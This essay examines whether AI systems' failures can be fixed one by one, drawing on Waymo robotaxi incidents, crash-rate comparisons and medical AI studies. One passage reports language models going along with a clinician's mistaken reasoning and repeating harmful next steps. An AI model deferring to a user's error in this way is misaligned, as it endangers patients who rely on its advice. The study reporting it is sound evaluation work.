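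Some systems have no safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and switching off a ventilator may kill the patient. Engineers can sometimes provide a simpler backup that keeps the essential function going, but it needs to work without the part that failed. In other systems, stopping protects some people but harms others, as when an exchange halts trading and investors cannot sell.

Sometimes a person is available to ask but has no time to think. This is a danger even when the decision is whether to launch nuclear weapons. Adding staff does not help if the physical process is faster than any human response. The system must then act without human input, or its designers must slow the process down.

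The system may also be more accurate than any person it could ask. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 74% on written diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians working with the AI were right 81% of the time, while the AI was right 90% of the time. Passing every case to these physicians would probably have increased the number of errors.

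A physician who is less accurate than the AI overall could still be better at the few cases that confuse it, so these averages don't show that people would do worse on the cases a system refers. The comparison has to cover all the referred cases, including the easy ones. Suppose that helpers in the worked example get 10% of the hard cases wrong. With the better detector, they would make 99 errors on the 990 hard cases, down from 990. But if they also got about 1.8% of the 49,950 easy referrals wrong, they would make another 891 errors and cancel the whole benefit. With the weaker detector, an error rate of about 1.1% on easy cases would be enough to cancel it. A company that tests its helpers only on difficult cases could therefore miss most of the harm its fallback causes.

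## Self-driving taxis

Robotaxis offer the best public evidence on whether software fixes last, because US companies must report crashes to the government and file a notice when they recall faulty software. Most of it concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They crash much less often than human drivers do, but they have repeated some mistakes after the company tried to fix them.

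### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers behind the bus must wait, and on most roads oncoming drivers must too. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

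The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop sign. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

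They were right. Atlanta's schools had counted six incidents since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

Waymo explained the cause that December in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. This feature had existed for some time but caused the problem only after a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour.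 Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September.

The rules for keeping out of a bus's way and for waiting while it loads conflicted only because engineers changed a third part of the software, so testing each rule separately would probably not have revealed the fault.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. They updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that waiting for the bus takes priority over getting out of its way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said it had caused no collisions.

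This fault probably does not explain every incident. Atlanta's count began in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, although Austin alone had reported 19 incidents.

### After the school-bus fix

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The cars could easily have followed this schedule, but Waymo refused. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

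A reasonable argument for refusing is that, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, taking them off the road for eight hours a day would put some passengers in more dangerous cars. But the children getting off the bus are not those passengers, and a lower crash rate across the whole city doesn't show that the children were safer.

In December, Waymo met with the district and they collected data together on the buses' light patterns in various conditions, according to a company statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This suggests that Waymo suspected a second problem, that some cars were failing to recognise the flashing lights. The November update can't fix that, because it changed only what a car does once it has recognised them.

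An incident on 12 January 2026 involved both that second problem and a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

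The car had correctly stopped and could have waited for the bus to leave without much harm, but the fallback led it to move. Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "no" before the car moves, since a wrong "no" could kill a child, and the only harm from a wrong "yes" is a delay to an empty car.

Human drivers made the same mistake that morning, when five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo points out that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's cars had 24 violations by mid-January, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports.

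These totals don't show whether Waymo's cars or people drive better around buses, because Waymo's statement doesn't give its cars' share of the traffic that encountered stopped buses. At the old rate, people would have committed about 5,000 violations over the same five months, or roughly 200 for each one by a Waymo car. Waymo's cars were therefore better than people only if their share was more than about 0.5%. If the district's campaign had already halved the number of human violations, as it may have, the threshold would be about 1%.

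### Did the school-bus fix work?

The November update may have helped, but it did not end the violations. Austin counted 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year and five more in the next two months, which included the Christmas holidays.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said that every car had the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the timing of the incidents is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. About two months passed between the spread of the faulty release and the completion of the update, and almost a year between the update and the query, so even a much lower rate of violations after the update could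 have produced most of the total.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly good evidence of improvement. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News. At the winter's rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 12 violations in the roughly five months of school between the end of March and the query. If the cameras and the police worked as before, a count of zero would be very unlikely by chance.

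But some violations never lead to a citation. The police issued none for the first known case of the priority-vehicle fault, which Waymo discovered through its own monitoring. We also can't tell from the absence of citations whether the cars now recognise buses better or meet fewer of them, for example because Waymo changed their routes. If Waymo's account is right and the software did improve, the problem could be repaired, but the repair took about six months from the first broadcast and more than one attempt.

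### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down instead of stopping. It ended up in a creek, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

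Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company had responded on the day of the accident by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still working on a final one when it filed the report in May.

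The restriction failed within weeks, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May. Waymo said the flooding came before any official weather alert and before its own safeguards could take effect, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that one of the newspaper's videographers got stuck three times on one trip in a Waymo taxi. The taxi first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded car park, where a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it reached a flooded road under a bridge, where she could see traffic getting through in the left lane. The taxi took the right lane, which had deeper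 water, and an agent had to reverse it again.

Many human drivers did no better that day, and the storm submerged several ordinary cars. Still, the passenger's observation about the two lanes is a good example of the reasoning that proponents of general intelligence have in mind. Someone who doesn't know how deep the water is can tell which lane is safer by watching other cars.

Waymo paused service in several cities and resumed about a week later. In November 2026, it paused service in San Francisco after its cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company did not answer an Atlanta newspaper's question about what its cars would do if a water main burst, a case where weather controls would not help.

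### Roadworks on freeways

Waymo has had similar trouble with freeway roadworks. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted some freeway driving, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into closed lanes, according to Jacobs in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*.

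Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, recalled the cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). That autumn, three of its cars drove into an area closed for construction south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in other states too.

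CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports two possible causes from Waymo's June recall notice. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles both the school-bus fault, in which the software prioritised getting out of the way over staying still, and the San Antonio flood, where it detected the water but did not give it enough weight to stop the car.

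If these failures share a cause, it is how the software weighs one danger against another, and fixing that might have prevented all three. But the November 2025 update only changed the priority between two particular rules, and it did not prevent the flood or construction incidents. The similarity may also be superficial, since nearly any driving mistake can be described as giving something the wrong priority.

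Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. In the second case, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had already updated its cars to deal with this. Three months earlier, the company had used an officer directing traffic as an example of a scene where its vision-language model helps. It is unclear whether that model played any part in the collision, but having broad knowledge available was evidently not enough to prevent the failure.

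### When many cars fail at once

Seven cars driving into the same closed lanes is a correlated failure, since every car runs the same software. A larger correlated failure happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco and Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that the light is out. The power cut caused so many of these requests at once that some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

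A test of one car at one dead traffic light would have gone well without revealing the shortage of helpers. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less help. This should shorten the queue, but fewer people will be checking the cars' decisions.

Correlated failures are more serious than the same number of isolated ones. A single stalled car is a nuisance, but many cars stalled at once can block an ambulance or a fire engine when a city most needs them.

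### A failure after the first impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

Pulling over is a standard fallback and is usually right after a minor side collision, because it clears the road. It was terrible here because a person was under the car. The fallback depended on the car correctly identifying what had just happened, when its information was unusually poor. Developers could easily miss such a failure, because a simulated test that ends at the first impact would not reach it.

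California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Crash statistics would show little of what made this case so serious, because it would be recorded as one crash with a serious injury whether or not the car dragged the woman down the street.

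### How often the cars crash

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has published its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
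| Serious-injury crashes | 95% fewer | Not given |
| All injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes a person would probably report to police | Not given | 68% fewer |

The 95% figure is based on few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had three. Such a small count can vary a lot by chance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a very large reduction, but the data are much weaker evidence about deaths, which are rarer.

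Waymo builds its human baseline from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. The baseline includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights each area by how much it drives there, because busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average crash in the police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would understate the human rate by nearly half.

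Another adjustment makes Waymo look better. An estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to include them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, but the national estimate may not fit every city. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, its true advantage there would be larger than the reported one.

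The IIHS researchers began with crashes that companies had reported to the government. They removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. Some decisions required judgement. For example, the researchers usually assumed that nobody would report a crash if someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

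The two groups used different methods, so their agreement on injury crashes is reassuring. But their results are not fully independent, because both groups relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports.

Their results for individual cities differ more. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Some of the gap must come from counting different kinds of crash in different years. Waymo's adjustment for busy districts may explain more, because it can considerably raise the human crash rate in a city with a dense centre. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than among human drivers, but the sample was small because Waymo had only just begun limited service there. Waymo's newer figures, based on 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

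### What the comparisons leave out

Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is the right baseline for testing whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such people because there is too little data on how many miles they drive. Waymo's baseline also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

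Waymo sometimes uses a computer model of an attentive human driver to examine a single crash. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that the child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's model, an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

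The model may well be right about the braking, but a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car might already have been going slower than 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time, including how fast they drive.

The baseline leaves out freeways, where California considered Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard", so it can't show whether they are safer than human drivers there. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two cars behind it swerved into each other, Waymo's count would not include the crash. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the exclusion is fair, but it could hide harm if robotaxis stop in odd places more often than people do.

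A robotaxi can also cause harm without crashing. If it blocks an ambulance, a patient may die of a heart attack, and the death will not appear in any crash database.

### A good average and persistent failures

The school-bus violations reported in Atlanta and Austin do not affect Waymo's crash rate, because none of them caused a collision. The same is true of the construction-zone incidents that led to the California ban. A company could therefore have the same excellent crash rate whether or not it had fixed these failures.

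These failures weren't extremely rare, either. Waymo linked 12 citations from a period of about seven weeks to the priority-vehicle fault. Its cars drove roughly 14 million miles in that time, so there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. By comparison, its cars are in a crash that injures someone about once per 1.5 million miles.

If one in ten of Austin's 24 violations had seriously injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen from three serious-injury crashes to five or six, which is still about 90% below the human rate. But most people would consider it a scandal if a company knew about such a fault and kept driving near schools. Whether it is enough for self-driving taxis to be safer than human drivers on average depends partly on how we judge cases like this.

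Waymo's crash rate can be low despite these failures because its largest advantages over human drivers are in ordinary traffic. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer involving a single vehicle. Automation should help prevent such crashes because it removes the risk of a drunk driver or one looking at a phone.

Waymo's record is evidence against the claim that safe driving needs general intelligence, but it gives less support than one might expect to the view that failures can be fixed one by one. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile has been falling, as it would if repairs were accumulating. But the rate could also be falling because Waymo now drives in easier places, and the freeway failures came back after the company had tried to fix them.

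These failures are also poor examples of endless novelty, because school buses, roadworks and floods appear in any driver's handbook. Engineers knew about all of them and still needed several attempts, so making a repair cover every variation of a situation was harder than foreseeing that kind of situation. A better measure of progress would be the failure rate for each kind of situation, such as violations per stopped school bus, alongside the human rate. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so it should be able to calculate its own rate.

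### Other operators

Much less is known about other companies' cars. In the United States, operators must report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive or whether a person was supervising. Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage and the others do not, so IIHS concludes that nobody can know how often the others' cars crash. It counted 50 probable police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either.

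Raw crash counts are misleading on their own. Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 self-driving car crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). But Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest.

Tesla says its technology is safer than human drivers. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. An investigation opened that soon provides almost no evidence about the crash rate. Tesla also has a huge amount of data from customers' cars that use its driver-assistance software, but the drivers of those cars are supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The data can help engineers find failures, but because they measure the software and the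 driver together, they cannot show what would have happened with nobody at the wheel.

Even full mileage figures would not show much about a small fleet's safety at first. Human drivers in Waymo's baseline have a serious-injury crash about once every five million miles, so a company whose cars were only as safe as those drivers would probably complete two million miles without one.

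## Medicine

Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. The company's low crash rate did not show this, but anyone on the street could see it. In medicine, software can fail a group of patients whom nobody has identified as a group, so nobody counts the failures.

### How a good average can hide a deadly subgroup

Suppose that 1,000 people with cancer have a scan, and 50 of them have a rare, aggressive kind. A model finds 95% of the cancers but misses half of the aggressive ones, so it misses 25 aggressive cancers and 25 of the 950 common ones. If missing an aggressive cancer kills 60% of patients and missing a common one kills 10%, the misses cause 17.5 deaths on average, 15 of them from the aggressive kind. In this invented example, aggressive cancers are 5% of all the cancers but account for 86% of the deaths from missed ones, while the model's overall detection rate is still 95%.

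A single label such as "lung cancer" covers several groups of cases that look different and need different care. If the data do not mark these groups, a model can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Serious diseases are usually rarer than mild ones, so the model may have learned least about the patients in most danger.

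Their clearest example is a collapsed lung. They tested a model built on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

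In the test images, 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs were already being treated with a drain, and the model had apparently learned to detect the drain. It was most likely to miss the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

The gap can also be smaller. One model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures in the test.

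Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. Doctors can list the important groups in advance and label the test cases, but they will miss any group they don't think of. A doctor can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the chest drain problem was found, but may overlook a rare pattern. Software can also cluster cases that the model represents similarly and flag the clusters with many errors. This worked for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one, but it did not separate out degenerative joint disease in another collection.

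Some groups have no medical name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can fail because of small differences in how hospitals take images, which patient records do not mention. Clustering may miss these groups too, because networks learn during training to ignore such differences.

Hidden stratification mainly makes failures hard to find, so it is not strong evidence that they can't be fixed. Once the radiologist had noticed the drains, developers could label them and collect more X-rays of untreated patients.

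### Repairing a sepsis alarm

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but caught only a third of those who developed sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests.

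Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection. Epic had also checked the model against labels that did not follow the clinical definition of sepsis, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model that uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own records.

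Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table shows the new version's results with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| Health system | AUC | Alarm threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis patients excluded |
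|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Most alarms are still false because few patients get sepsis. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. The model also flagged 17% of the other 959, or 163 people, so only 25 of the 188 flagged patients developed sepsis. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

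The last column matters because the model is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available. The study excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. If we count them as missed, the model gave advance warning in about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. The thresholds also differ so much that Michigan would catch fewer cases if it used Emory's threshold.

The repair clearly improved the model but did not make it more general. It also reached patients slowly. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, more than 100 health organisations were still using the original. Waymo, by comparison, took two weeks to update all its cars for the school-bus fault. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

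### An eye test that can refuse

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. Its operating domain is limited to detecting more than mild damage in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with diabetic retinal damage.

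*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to the decision. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the test. The company froze the software before the trial began. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took better images of the same eyes, and specialists in Wisconsin used them to determine who had the disease.

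Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the software found 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) was 90.7%. Both beat the targets the company had discussed with the FDA, 85% and 82.5%. A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory photographs, about ten percentage points higher than in real clinics.

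Most of the misses were milder cases, and the software caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. This is the opposite of the chest-drain problem, but 16 people are too few to prove much, since a test that missed 17% of such patients would still catch all 16 about one time in 20.

A separate part of the software checks whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, prompts the operator to try again or to use drops that widen the pupils. The software still gave no result for 33 of 852 people, or about 4%. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would send sick people home.

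This is a form of selective prediction based on the quality of the picture instead of the model's confidence in its diagnosis. Blur and bad lighting are much easier to detect than an unfamiliar disease, but a sharp photograph of a different problem passes the check. The software did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. It was not designed to find either disease, but a patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

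### Breast screening with a human reader

Narrow systems can also work alongside doctors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. According to Lund University, AI in the other group scored each scan for risk, marked anything suspicious, and sent every scan to either one or two radiologists.

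The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the aim was only to show that AI did no worse. Standard screening caught 73.8% of cancers, according to epocrates, while screening with AI caught about 80%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

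ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. The 29% increase is roughly 76 extra cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might therefore have been found at the next screening anyway, or never have caused harm.

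The trial also included a separate analysis of aggressive cancers, which is the right check for a deadly subgroup. Femtech Insider reports 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers with AI, a result the software's maker has publicised. This is encouraging, but it is based on even fewer cases than the overall comparison.

### Approving repairs in advance

A company that sells authorised medical software in the United States normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety. This protects patients from bad updates but delays good ones. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

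- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model to work with a new scanner
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, including the scores it must reach
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

If the FDA approves the plan, the company can release any update that follows it without applying again. A change that goes beyond the plan, such as adding a new disease, still needs a new application.

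This formalizes incremental tuning. It has an advantage over informal repair because the company must set the pass mark before it sees the results. But the company must also describe its repairs before it knows what will go wrong, and the pass mark may be an average.

Suppose an updated version of the cancer model detects 12 more of the common cancers and ten fewer of the aggressive ones. Overall sensitivity rises from 95.0% to 95.2%, so the update passes, but expected deaths rise from 17.5 to 22.3. A separate pass mark for aggressive cancers would block the update if someone had already identified them as a group and the test included enough of them. A test with 200 cancers would include only about ten aggressive ones.

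Larger changes may call for a new trial. The maker of the diabetic eye test wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the maker tested this version on new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023, with advice from the FDA on the design.

### General models in the clinic

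One trial could evaluate the eye test because the test answers only one question. Doctors and patients ask a large language model about almost anything, so researchers have to test it on a sample of problems.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made 1,000 variants by changing details. For each case, specialists rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model could lose marks for recommending something harmful or for leaving out something important.

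Twenty recent language models and four clinical AI tools gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who reads a list of sensible suggestions may not notice that an urgent test is missing. Prompts that encouraged complete answers helped the general models but made the clinical tools worse. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

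These figures describe written advice that nobody carried out, so they are not injury rates. A test of 100 cases also gives little information about a mistake that happens once in 1,000 consultations.

Wu and colleagues then asked 101 doctors to write plans for six cases each, some with ordinary reference material, some with GPT-5.4, and some with any tool they liked. AI improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored below plans that leading models wrote alone, partly because the doctors left out useful suggestions from the AI. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment had trusted bad advice too much, but simply telling doctors to be more sceptical could lead them to ignore more good advice.

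A larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), tested a tool based on a general OpenAI model in ordinary care at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda had previously used decision trees for common conditions, but they could not cover the variety of problems its staff see each day. The new tool checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes.

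The study, which OpenAI helped run, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. These figures combine minor and serious mistakes, so they do not give a rate of severe error. There was no clear difference between the groups in how patients felt afterwards.

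### Fewer errors or different ones?

The Penda results suggest that a general model can reduce errors across a wide range of problems, where a set of fixed rules had worked poorly. But no study here compares a general model with a narrow one on the same task and the same patients. It is therefore unclear which makes fewer dangerous errors, though there is stronger evidence that they make different ones.

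A language model is more likely to leave something out or go along with its user than to rely on an irrelevant object, as the chest X-ray model did. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models a clinician's mistaken reasoning, and many repeated the harmful next steps it contained. The researchers then kept only the recommendations that a model made in most of its answers to the same question. For ten of the models, this removed every recommendation that could have killed the patient.

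Such voting helps only with random errors. The other 11 models consistently repeated at least some deadly advice, so developers would have to deal with those failures another way.

Developers may also lack a reliable automatic way to count such errors. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which doctors judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions unsafe. It also cites a finding that language models used as judges barely agree with one another on absolute scores. If they disagree as much when scoring harm, a company that monitors its chatbot with one model might get a very different error rate by switching to another.

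### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic decides whether patients can renew prescriptions. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes injections and addictive drugs. State and federal law do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement afterwards and called for the trial to be suspended immediately.

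The plan is to reduce human review in stages. Doctors first approve every renewal, then check 10% of cases, and finally check random samples. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that doctors were still approving every renewal in October.

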